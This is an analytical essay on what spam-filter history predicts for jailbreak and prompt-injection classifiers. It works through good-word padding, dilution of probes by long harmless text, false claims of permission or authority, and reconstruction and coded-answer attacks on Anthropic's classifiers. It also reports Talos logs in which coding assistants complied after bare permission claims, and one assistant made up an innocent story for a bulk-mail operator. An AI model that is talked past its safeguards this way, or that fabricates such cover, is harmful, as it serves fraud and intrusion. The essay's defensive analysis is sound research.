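# What the history of spam filtering predicts for jailbreak and prompt-injection classifiers

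## How spam filters and language-model guardrails work

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into messages to deliver and messages to set aside. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* defines spam narrowly as unsolicited commercial email from someone the recipient does not know. A guardrail classifier does a similar job for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It labels the model's input or output as allowed or not. Some guardrail classifiers are separate programs, and others are small components attached to the language model. Like most modern spam filters, guardrail classifiers learn from labelled examples and give each text a score. The main difficulty is also the same, because some of the people writing the text want to get past the classifier.

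### The statistical spam filter

Early spam filters were lists of rules that people wrote by hand. Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002) reported that a single rule, blocking any message with the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly blocked 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The remaining spam was much harder to catch because stricter rules also blocked more legitimate messages. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) pointed out that somebody also had to keep rewriting the rules as junk mail changed, and that a rule gives only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence.

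Sahami and colleagues instead built a filter that learned from mail people had already sorted. Their program described each message with yes-or-no features, most of them recording whether a particular word appeared. The fullest version also used about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other clues, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu. The program kept the 500 most informative features. In a small test of 251 messages, it caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail.

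The method behind this filter, naive Bayes, comes down to addition. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), write the score of a message with features $X_1, \dots, X_n$ as

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

The first term depends on the base rate, the share of all mail that is spam. Every other term is the weight of one feature, which is positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class. This is false, since words like "click" and "here" often appear together, but without the assumption the filter could not simply add up a separate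 weight for each feature.

Graham's filter was a variant that started from even odds and used only the fifteen words in a message whose probabilities were furthest from neutral. One borderline spam in the essay contained "madam" and "promotion", each of which gave a 0.99 probability of spam, but also "shortest" and "sorry", which were much more common in Graham's real mail. In natural logarithms, "madam" adds 4.6 to the score and "shortest" subtracts 3.0. The seven words that pointed towards spam add up to 21.5, and the eight that pointed away from it add up to −19.3. The total of about 2.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.9027, just above the threshold of 0.9. One more word strongly associated with real mail would have put the message in the inbox. Spammers exploit this in a good-word attack by adding such words on purpose.

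Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams per 1,000 with no legitimate mail blocked. His filter was trained and tested on one person's mail, and he thought filters should be trained on each user's own mail. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports that an earlier statistical filter, by Pantel and Lin, caught only 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate messages.

The weights can also come from other training methods. Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which for this task is equivalent to logistic regression. Both filters have one weight per feature and a threshold, but maximum entropy training picks the weights that best predict the labels, whereas naive Bayes models how often each word occurs in each class. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, using just under 290,000 features. When both blocked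 legitimate mail at the same rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam.

### Two errors and a threshold

A false positive is a harmless message that a filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful message that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail blocked, and the false negative rate is the share of spam delivered. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail, and raising it does the reverse. A filter's decision boundary is the line between what it blocks and what it allows. Moving the threshold shifts that line but doesn't make the filter any better at distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones.

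The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Graham thought that, for most users, losing a legitimate message was an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam message. Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if its probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. Fawcett adds that a false positive does more harm if the filter deletes mail outright than if it moves mail to a folder, and that only the user knows how much a lost message matters. The base rate also varies. In one user's mail, which Fawcett cites, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

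SpamBayes, a popular free filter, scored each message from 0 to 1 and had two thresholds. By default, it labelled messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as "unsure" (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, 2008). The unsure label left some hard decisions to the user, so the more messages got that label, the less time the filter saved.

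### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train language models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who uses prompts to get help that the model's safeguards are meant to block. For example, suppose a school's homework assistant is allowed to give hints but not full solutions. A pupil tells it that they are rehearsing a play in which a kindly teacher reads the answer sheet aloud, and it replies with the answers.

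*SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), separates jailbreaks that need one prompt from those that unfold over a conversation. People write some single prompts by hand and generate others with an automated search or a second language model. Other prompts hide the request in a code or in a language that safety training covered poorly. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that work on most of the forbidden questions in a domain, because a person who has one doesn't have to start over with each question.

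In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that a model will read on somebody else's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe, where the page's author has added, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to ignore the request and write a poem about cheese. The user gets the poem and may never see why. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, trace the problem to the way a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads as one stream. The poem is harmless, but many models now send email and run other software for their users. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, note that a planted instruction in such systems can trigger unauthorised actions or leak private data. They also count hostile text that users type in themselves as prompt injection.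 The narrower sense distinguishes third-party attackers from hostile users, and it is closer to spam, which an outsider sends to somebody who did not ask for it.

A guardrail gives the jailbreaker a second thing to get right. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, an attack on a model with an input guardrail succeeds only if

$$\text{Assess}(P) = \text{allow} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Judge}(R, G) = \text{true}$$

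where $P$ is the prompt, $R$ the model's response and $G$ the harmful goal. A prompt so garbled that it slips past the guardrail is useless if the answer is garbled too. Spammers had the same constraint, since a message that no filter can recognise may also fail to sell anything.

### Where guardrail classifiers sit

An input classifier examines the prompt, either before the language model starts or while it is working. To catch prompt injection, it must also examine any web pages or documents the model is about to read. An output classifier examines the answer. Many do so while the model is still producing it, so that they can cut it off partway. The system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier of each type. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which has an exchange classifier that evaluates the answer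 together with the question, because an answer that looks innocent alone may look suspicious beside the question.

The remaining position is inside the model. As a language model processes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its features. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind, start from the simplest version. It blocks a text of $n$ tokens when

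$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right) > \tau$$

Here $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$, $w$ the learned weights and $b$ a constant. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. This is again logistic regression, so a linear probe of 2026 has the same mathematical form as the maximum entropy spam filter of two decades earlier, with activations in place of words.

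The change of features matters, though, because a spammer could add or remove a feature directly by typing, whereas a jailbreaker can change a model's activations only indirectly, through the text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends activation monitors as a layer separate from input and output filters because they can often be harder to evade than filters that check only text. At Google DeepMind, however, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues redesigned them, and even the improved probes did not much reduce the success of adaptive attackers, who know of a defence and change their method in response.

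### The main kinds in use

Apart from probes, three kinds of classifier were common in 2025 and 2026. The first is a small text classifier trained only for this task. PromptGuard 2, one of the detectors that Shire and Kim tested, comes in a version with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the security company ProtectAI publishes another such detector. The second kind is a larger language model with extra training as a classifier. Llama Guard is the best-known public example, and Anthropic fine-tuned its small Claude Haiku models to do the same job. The third is an ordinary language model instructed to classify, as Kramár and colleagues did with several Gemini models and one fixed prompt. This requires no training, but checking every request with a model as capable as the one being guarded could double the cost of running the service.

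A probe takes almost no extra computation to run, because the language model has already computed the activations. It can also score close to much larger guard models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) compares a probe of 12.6 million parameters with two guard models of about 7 billion, WildGuard and MD-Judge, on BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled questions and answers. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, was 82.7%, against 84.4% for WildGuard and 86.7% for MD-Judge. Nobody in that comparison was trying to fool the probe, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker.

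Companies increasingly combine these classifiers. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe scores every request against two thresholds. Requests below the lower threshold go through, requests above the upper one are blocked, and a language model classifies the rest. The pair missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, with the language model handling under 10% of requests. SpamBayes has the same arrangement, except that a person reviews the unsure messages instead of a second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also send only suspicious exchanges to the classifier that needs more compute. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a similar system in its summary of OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. According to that summary, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model checks whether a reply breaks the rules.

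All of these systems can block harmless content or miss harmful content, but the false positive rates they tolerate differ widely. Lowd and Meek ran their spam experiments at a false positive rate of 10%, which they thought partly reflected users' labelling mistakes. Anthropic's researchers set several of their test classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

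### A classification of attacks

Researchers at Berkeley worked out a general scheme for attacks on learning systems, with spam as a running example. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the full version. It sorts attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the data from which the filter learns. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished filter.
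- **Security violation.** An integrity attack produces misses, so that harmful items get through. An availability attack produces false alarms or otherwise cuts people off from legitimate messages.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular message or victim, and an indiscriminate attack a broad class of them. Most real cases fall somewhere between.

Since the axes are independent, there are eight combinations. The first two axes give four, which Barreno and colleagues illustrate with hypothetical attacks on a spam filter:

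| | Misses (integrity) | False alarms (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| **Training (causative)** | Innocent-looking mail reuses the words of a coming spam, so that the retrained filter lets the spam through | Spam full of everyday words leads the retrained filter to block everyday mail |
| **Finished filter (exploratory)** | A spammer misspells and rewords a message until it passes | A spammer forges the victim's address as sender, and the bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

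Later writers mostly use other names. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli call causative attacks poisoning and exploratory ones evasion, and they add a third kind of violation, in which the attacker extracts private information about the system or its users. Lowd and Meek divide exploratory attacks into passive ones, in which the attacker makes educated guesses without feedback from the filter, and active ones, in which the attacker sends test messages to see which ones the filter blocks.

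Jailbreaks and prompt injections that get past a guardrail are exploratory integrity attacks, as are a spammer's misspellings. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning systems. They suspected that anyone who wanted to disrupt a service without touching its training data had easier ways to do it.

These filters rely on an assumption common to many learning methods, that future data will resemble the training data. Attackers choose what to send, so they can make sure it doesn't. A filter's accuracy on stored examples is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work against people trying to beat it.

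The scheme shows which attacks are possible, but the evidence that spammers used them is uneven. Fawcett took examples from live mail, where spammers were already breaking up words with punctuation and hidden code and padding messages with ordinary English. Biggio and Roli describe the wave of spam in 2006 and 2007 that hid its text inside pictures. Lowd and Meek, however, simulated their active attacks, and Nelson and colleagues poisoned a copy of SpamBayes with messages they had made themselves. Such experiments prove that a weakness exists, but not that any spammer found it worth exploiting. The evidence on guardrails also varies in realism, from incidents in deployed products, through paid attempts to break a system, down to benchmarks such as Shire and Kim's, in which the attacks are fixed in advance and get no feedback. A prediction from spam to guardrails therefore has to take into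 account what spammers did with real mail, what only researchers did, and what anyone has documented against a guardrail. If spammers relied on a technique for years and attackers have already used it against guardrails, there is good reason to expect more of it. A technique that only researchers used in the spam years is a much weaker guide, unless something about language models has made it easier or more rewarding.

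## Adding innocent words to a malicious message

A filter that adds up word weights counts an innocent word the same way whether it belongs to the message or the sender added it to lower the score. Suppose a spam message scores 2.5 and the filter blocks anything above 1.0. If the spammer adds two words with weights of −1.0 each, the score falls to 0.5 and the filter delivers the message, even though the sales pitch hasn't changed. Because filters of this type ignore word order, the spammer can put the added words at the bottom of the email, where few people will read them.

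Adding innocent words to a malicious message is called the good-word attack, which Lowd and Meek described as one of the most common techniques of their time. To do it well, spammers needed words with strongly negative weights. They couldn't look up the weights, so their success depended heavily on how well they could guess.

### Guessing which words are good

Lowd and Meek measured this with passive attacks on their two Hotmail filters, again at a false positive rate of 10%. They rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Any set of added words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. If the typical word on a spammer's list weighs −0.01, the spammer needs to add a hundred words to reach that total.

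| Words added | Needed against naive Bayes | Needed against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |

Adding random dictionary words backfired, because on average they had slightly positive weights in both filters and so made a message look more like spam. Most email was spam by then, and many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so an uncommon word had become a sign of spam. Common English words worked, but a spammer needed around a thousand of them, because they appear in both spam and legitimate mail and each one is weak evidence either way.

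The good lists came from comparing ordinary English with spam. Anyone can collect spam, and Lowd and Meek used a public archive of it. They ranked words by how much more often they occurred in news articles, in written or spoken British English, or on Usenet forums than in spam. A naive Bayes filter sets its weights in much the same way, but Lowd and Meek used public text in place of private mail. Only 112 words from the news list were enough to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 from the Usenet list were enough against maximum entropy. A spammer still had to know which filter was in use, because the news list was the worst of the four against maximum entropy, at 735 words, and the Usenet list was the worst against naive Bayes.

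The more accurate filter, maximum entropy, also had the more extreme weights. Its most innocent feature weighed −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes, so two such features would have been enough to disguise the median spam from it, while naive Bayes would have required eight. Attackers who guessed which words to add came nowhere near those numbers, but those who could send test messages got much closer. Lowd and Meek also briefly tried lowering the false positive rate to 5% and found both filters easier to beat. That makes sense, since with a higher threshold, a spam message's score doesn't have to drop as far to get through. By the same reasoning, guardrails that may block only 0.1% of ordinary conversations are considerably easier to evade by padding.

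Another early experiment had more mixed results. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu took one short spam advertising a spyware remover and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. None of the variants got past the filter CRM114. But with 50 common English words added, another filter, SpamBayes, moved 984 of the 1,000 variants from "spam" to "unsure", and with 100 words it labelled 943 of them legitimate. Random dictionary words also worked against SpamBayes, but it took about four times as many.

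That last result is hard to reconcile with the others. In a test by Graham-Cumming, the developer of another Bayesian filter, POPFile, only 0.04% of spam padded with random words got through. Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) relays a criticism that may explain the difference. Wittel and Wu's test emails had minimal headers, the lines that record where a message came from and how it travelled, and most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. A realistic spam message would have contained more evidence that it was spam, which the added words would have had to outweigh. The experiment also used only one spam message, so it is better evidence that filters differ than of how much padding SpamBayes could withstand in daily use.

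### Words that differ from one user to the next

Paul Graham had argued early on that the attack would fail. His filter counted only the fifteen most telling words, so a neutral word like "onion" could never displace "viagra", however often the spammer repeated it. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) wrote that only words unusually common in the recipient's own mail could do that, namely the names of friends and family and the vocabulary of the person's work. These words differ for every recipient, and a stranger writing to millions of people has no way to learn them.

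Lowd and Meek's results don't refute this, because they trained one filter for all Hotmail users. A shared filter learns only what its users have in common, so a list of words that gets spam past it to one user will work for all of them. Graham urged AOL and Microsoft to start everyone off with a filter built from all their users' mail, because he realised that many people would never train one themselves. That was sensible, but users then lack the protection of a private vocabulary until the filter has learned from their own mail. Wittel and Wu also thought that a filter shared across an organisation was an easier target.

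Guardrail classifiers resemble the shared filter. A company usually runs the same classifier on every user's requests, and an attacker can open an account. Some detectors are also free to download. Harmless-looking material that works for one attacker will therefore probably work for others, and Graham's defence is mostly unavailable.

### Scoring a message in pieces

Another defence leaves the good words in place and changes the arithmetic. The filter proposed by Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divides each message into segments, scores them separately and treats the message as spam if any segment is spam. For a message $B$ with segments $x_1, \dots, x_m$,

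$$P(\text{legit} \mid B) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(\text{legit} \mid x_j)$$

If one segment is almost certainly spam, its factor is close to zero, and so is the whole product, however innocent the other segments are. A good word can therefore offset bad words only in its own segment, whereas in an ordinary filter it offsets bad words anywhere in the message.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested the idea on 36,674 messages from a public collection, training on one batch and testing on the next in date order. They added as many as 500 good words to half of the spam. Only about a tenth of those words were among the 500 features the filters used, since a real spammer wouldn't know which features mattered. The figures below are the share of spam caught when the threshold was set so that 90% of blocked messages were spam.

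| Filter | No words added | 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, whole message | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Segments: top half and bottom half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Segments: spam-like, neutral and innocent words | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Because only half of the spam had padding, a catch rate of 50% means that the padding worked nearly every time.

Cutting messages in half helped less than one might expect, because a long enough block of good words spills into both halves. A spammer who knew about the cut could do even better by scattering good words throughout the spam. When Jorgensen and colleagues inserted three good words before and three after every six words of the original, the catch rate fell to 50.6%. Sorting words by their weights avoids this problem because a word's position doesn't matter.

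Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a filter that ignored innocent words altogether. It was immune to padding but never caught more than about 76% of spam. Innocent words are real evidence that a message is legitimate, and a filter that discards them does worse on ordinary mail. Even the best segment-based filter caught only 74% of spam when the simulated attacker knew every feature and added all the good ones to each message. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all of the filters defeated for practical purposes in that test.

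Spammers could use passages of ordinary prose instead of bare lists of words. Jorgensen and colleagues describe an experiment by Webb and others in which four filters, each up to 98% accurate on normal mail, fell to between 50% and 75% when the spam contained passages from real legitimate messages. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could hide a word list in plausible prose taken from the web or written by a language model. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, found that most earlier work in the area dealt with good words. One of the studies they review found that adding or replacing words was much more effective against conventional filters than breaking up or misspelling them.

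### Harmless text around a harmful request

For a guardrail classifier, the closest equivalent of a list of good words is a long stretch of harmless text. The effect is easiest to see in the simplest probe, which averages a score over all the tokens in a prompt. Take a harmful request of 50 tokens that score +4 each, and a probe that blocks any prompt with an average above 0. On its own the request averages 4. If it sits among 1,950 harmless tokens that score −0.2 each, the average is

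$$\frac{50 \times 4 + 1950 \times (-0.2)}{2000} = -0.095$$

and the probe lets it through. The numbers are invented, and in a real model the score of each token also depends on the text before it, but the arithmetic is that of the good-word attack. Kramár and colleagues developed a design called MultiMax that classifies long prompts more accurately than averaging does, and their findings fed into the probes that Google DeepMind deployed against the use of Gemini for cyberattacks.

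Dilution also affects full language models. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested Llama 3 on texts with a fixed number of harmful sentences and a growing number of harmless ones. The model became worse at picking out the harmful sentences as their share fell. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports a related problem in guardrails that are themselves language models, such as Llama Guard. Many chatbots look up documents and attach them to the user's question before answering. When such documents were attached to over 6,000 harmful questions, guardrails changed some of their verdicts on both the questions and the answers. The extra text in these two experiments was not designed to fool a classifier.

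These results leave open whether the length or the content of the added text matters. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested the two separately on ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector by surrounding planted instructions that had no harmful wording with up to 600 characters of either a coherent, harmless document or meaningless filler. At the full length, the detector gave the instructions an average attack probability of 0.007 inside the document and 0.600 inside the filler. This is similar to Lowd and Meek's finding that junk raises suspicion and text resembling legitimate material lowers it. However, the result comes from one detector in a small study. Biswas also tested Prompt Guard 2, which scored the same instructions near zero with or without surrounding text, so padding could hardly lower its scores.

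In a prompt injection, the attacker often doesn't have to add innocent text, because a résumé or research paper already consists of it. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in papers, résumés, code changes and email threads that were thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long. ProtectAI's detector flagged nothing, so it missed every attack. Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly every attack but also flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless documents, depending on the type. Liu and colleagues did not report these detectors' results on short versions of the documents, so it isn't clear how much of the failure is due to length. The language models easily found the planted instructions. Without any defence, for example, Llama 3.1 8B followed even the crudest ones in every paper and résumé.

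### Scanning long documents in segments

Developers of injection detectors have arrived at much the same remedy as Jorgensen and colleagues. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) slides a 15-word window along a document, five words at a time, and scores the document by its most suspicious window, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score. The researchers tested it on emails cut to lengths between 20 and 2,000 words, with 500 harmless and 500 attacked documents at each length. At a threshold that produced no false positives, the detector caught between 95.4% and 99.8% of the attacks, and longer documents posed little problem.

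Catching the last few attacks was expensive, however. With the threshold low enough to catch all of them, the detector falsely flagged 0.2% of the 20-word documents but 29.6% of the 2,000-word ones. Every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. A 20-word document contains two windows and a 2,000-word document contains 398. If each harmless window had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off the detector, the false positive rates would be

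$$1 - 0.999^{2} \approx 0.2\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.999^{398} \approx 33\%$$

The match with the measured rates is partly luck, since the windows overlap and the threshold changed with the length, but it shows why a detector cannot simply use more, smaller segments. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they split their long documents for other detectors. Larger segments missed more attacks, and smaller ones caused more false alarms.

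Where the text is split matters too, as it did for spam. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a method that starts a new segment wherever the meaning shifts sharply from one word to the next, so planted text and the text around it tend to end up in different segments. Liu and colleagues paired it with a separate detector and deleted whatever it identified as planted. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 94–100% to 32–56%. This is a real improvement, but it would do little to stop an attacker who can try several documents. Checking segments separately can also miss jailbreaks, because a request may be harmful only as a whole. Attackers exploit this by splitting requests into pieces.

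### Claims of permission

Jailbreakers can also justify their requests, which spammers had little reason to do. A request for help breaking into a server looks quite different if the user owns the server or has been hired to test it. Security professionals often tell language models this, so a claim of permission is evidence that a request is legitimate, much as a colleague's name was in Graham's mail, although anybody can make the same claim.

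The best evidence that attackers rely on adding innocent words is in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor leave logs of users' prompts on the computers they run on, and Talos collected logs from people who were attacking systems, running scams or looking for vulnerabilities. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission for what they were asking, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Claims to own the target equipment were among the most common. Users also succeeded by describing the task as part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. One fraudster wrote the claim of permission into the assistant's permanent memory, so it applied to every later session.

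In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail operation had tens of millions of address records and wanted to find out which addresses were live by sending everyone a notice about a change in privacy policy. The model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up for the service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then said that the addresses belonged to former users of their own site. The model stopped objecting and made up an innocent explanation for why the files were named after other companies. Talos looked into the site's history and found evidence against the operator's claim.

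Models did not always comply. Some required written proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems. Another wrote a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic, then became increasingly reluctant to help the user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. After refusals, one user switched to a model without safeguards.

Talos doesn't give a success rate, and its logs come from people who carelessly left them where others could find them. The logs are also better evidence of when models refuse than of how guardrail classifiers perform, since they don't record what score a separate classifier gave the same text. Still, these were real attackers, and many of them found that a plain assertion was enough, which gave them no reason to learn anything more elaborate.

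False claims of authority also make prompt injections more effective. Liu and colleagues wrote injections falsely attributed to somebody important, such as a conference's organisers or a senior engineer. When GPT-4.1 was summarising emails, these attacks succeeded 68% of the time, while older hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. Against the newer GPT-5.6, false authority succeeded in 61% of cases across all four tasks, compared with 8% of cases in which the model produced the desired answer without any attack. These figures again describe attacks on a model with no classifier in front of it. False authority is easier to detect in prompt injections than in jailbreaks, because there is no legitimate reason for a résumé to contain instructions for the software that reads it. A classifier can count any claim of authority in a document as a warning sign, but it can't do the same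 with claims from users, because some of them really do have permission.

### Whether reading for meaning solves the problem

A classifier built on a language model doesn't add up separate scores for each word, so a list of innocent words should do little to help an attacker. Meaningless filler raised the score of ProtectAI's detector, which supports this. But vocabulary still strongly affects small detectors. When Biswas gave three of them harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, they flagged between 13% and 46% of the prompts.

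Larger models seem to be better at detecting these attacks. Biswas also instructed an ordinary 7-billion-parameter language model to act as the detector, and tested it on documents with planted instructions that contained nothing harmful in themselves. Given one attacked and one harmless document at random, it would score the attacked one higher about 91% of the time. The three small detectors would do so between 42% and 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The larger model still missed 80.5% of these attacks, because Biswas had set its threshold on short prompts typed directly by users. A better threshold could catch many of the attacks it missed, but no threshold would have worked well for the small detectors.

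But a classifier that understands language can also be misled by what a message says about itself. Biswas added a note to each attack assuring the classifier that the content was safe. The language model, the more capable detector, took the assurance into account, and its miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%. The larger of the two Prompt Guard 2 versions tested missed fewer attacks with the note added (4.3%, down from 55.7%), apparently because the note's commanding tone looked like an injection.

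Even a classifier that correctly interprets a user's claim to own a server may have no way to check it. If it ignored all such claims, it would turn away the professionals for whom they are true, much as the spam filter that ignored innocent words caught a quarter less spam. This matters less where the answer would be dangerous in anyone's hands. A developer can decide that nobody gets instructions for a biological weapon, and an output classifier can then judge the answer without considering the user's story. In computer security, however, the same request may come from a defender or an intruder, so claims of permission will probably keep working as long as the classifier has only the text of the conversation.

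## Disguising content so that the filter cannot read it

An attacker can disguise malicious content so that the filter doesn't recognise it, rather than leave it in plain view and try to outweigh it with innocent words or false claims of permission. This works only if the intended reader can understand the disguised content and the filter can't. It stops working if the filter gets better at reading such content, or if the disguise makes the content unreadable to the intended reader too.

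### Broken words and hidden code

Early spam was easy to recognise. Fawcett's example is the subject line "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which a filter could block by looking for the exact phrase. When filters began to scan the body of each message for words like "viagra", spammers put punctuation inside the words and wrote "v.ia.g.ra". Others used HTML, the code that tells a mail program how to display a message. They could split a word like "click" with an HTML comment, a note that the program does not display. The recipient saw an ordinary word, while a filter that scanned the underlying code found two meaningless fragments.

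In a filter that adds up word weights, breaking up a word removes its weight from the total. In Paul Graham's borderline spam, "madam" contributed 4.6 to a total of 2.2. If the sender had written "m.adam" and that string was new to the filter, the filter would have had no evidence about it. The total would have fallen to −2.4, or a spam probability of about 8%, ignoring whichever word replaced "madam" among the fifteen that Graham's filter counted.

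Some filters responded by deleting stray punctuation and fake HTML before scanning the text. They also counted the deleted material as evidence of spam, because people writing ordinary mail have almost no reason to hide code inside a word. Fawcett predicted that developers would spend less effort on learning algorithms and more on finding features that could handle each new kind of distortion.

Spammers also used HTML to hide padding from the recipient while leaving it in place for the filter. The prompt injection described earlier, white text on a white web page, is very similar.

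### Text inside pictures

In 2005, spammers began putting the whole message in an attached picture. This left text classifiers with almost nothing to score, while the recipient saw a normal advertisement. According to Biggio and Roli, there was so much image spam in 2006 and 2007 that developers quickly produced two countermeasures. The first stored a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) of each known spam image and blocked any later image with the same hash. The second used optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the picture back into text, which an ordinary filter could then score.

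Spammers responded by adding random noise to their images while keeping the message readable to people. A few altered pixels are enough to change a simple hash, and stray dots and lines cause OCR errors by breaking up the outlines of the letters. Biggio and Roli point out that the noise resembled that in CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. Websites used CAPTCHAs to keep out spammers' programs, so spammers and their opponents both relied on the same weakness in machine vision.

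Developers then trained classifiers on low-level visual features of the images. Such a classifier only has to learn how spam images differ from the pictures people normally send each other, for example in having heavy noise, and can do this without reading the text. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and Roli do not attribute the decline to any particular countermeasure, and spammers may have found something more profitable.

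Developers of spam filters could therefore either undo a disguise and read the content underneath, or treat the disguise itself as suspicious. Developers of guardrails have tried both approaches.

### Small classifiers and larger models

A jailbreak works only if the language model can interpret the request and the user can understand the answer. An attacker can disguise the request, the answer or both, and the guardrail has to detect the jailbreak from whatever it receives.

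The guardrail is often less capable than the model it protects, because companies don't want to pay for a second model as capable as the first. In the version of Anthropic's first system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the prompt classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 and the answer classifier was smaller still, while the model they protected was the more capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. A harmful request might therefore get through in any disguise that Sonnet could decode but the classifiers couldn't.

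Anthropic had anticipated some of this in its original *Constitutional Classifiers* system. Its researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a coded conversation, even if nothing else in them looked harmful. They also translated and reworded their training examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

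In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless found two kinds of attack that worked. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into pieces, scatters them through harmless material and tells the model to put them back together. The input classifier receives the request only in pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to answer in coded language, so that the answer looks innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. Standard encodings are less of a problem, because a classifier can decode them without the prompt.

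Both attacks exploited the way the work was divided between the classifiers. One classifier received the instructions for the code and the other received the message. Because neither received both, each could perform its own task well and still miss the attack.

### What disguise costs the attacker

A language model does worse at a task when it also has to decode the request and encode its answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the plain questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one method that split up the request and disguised the answer, and to 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The first method removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

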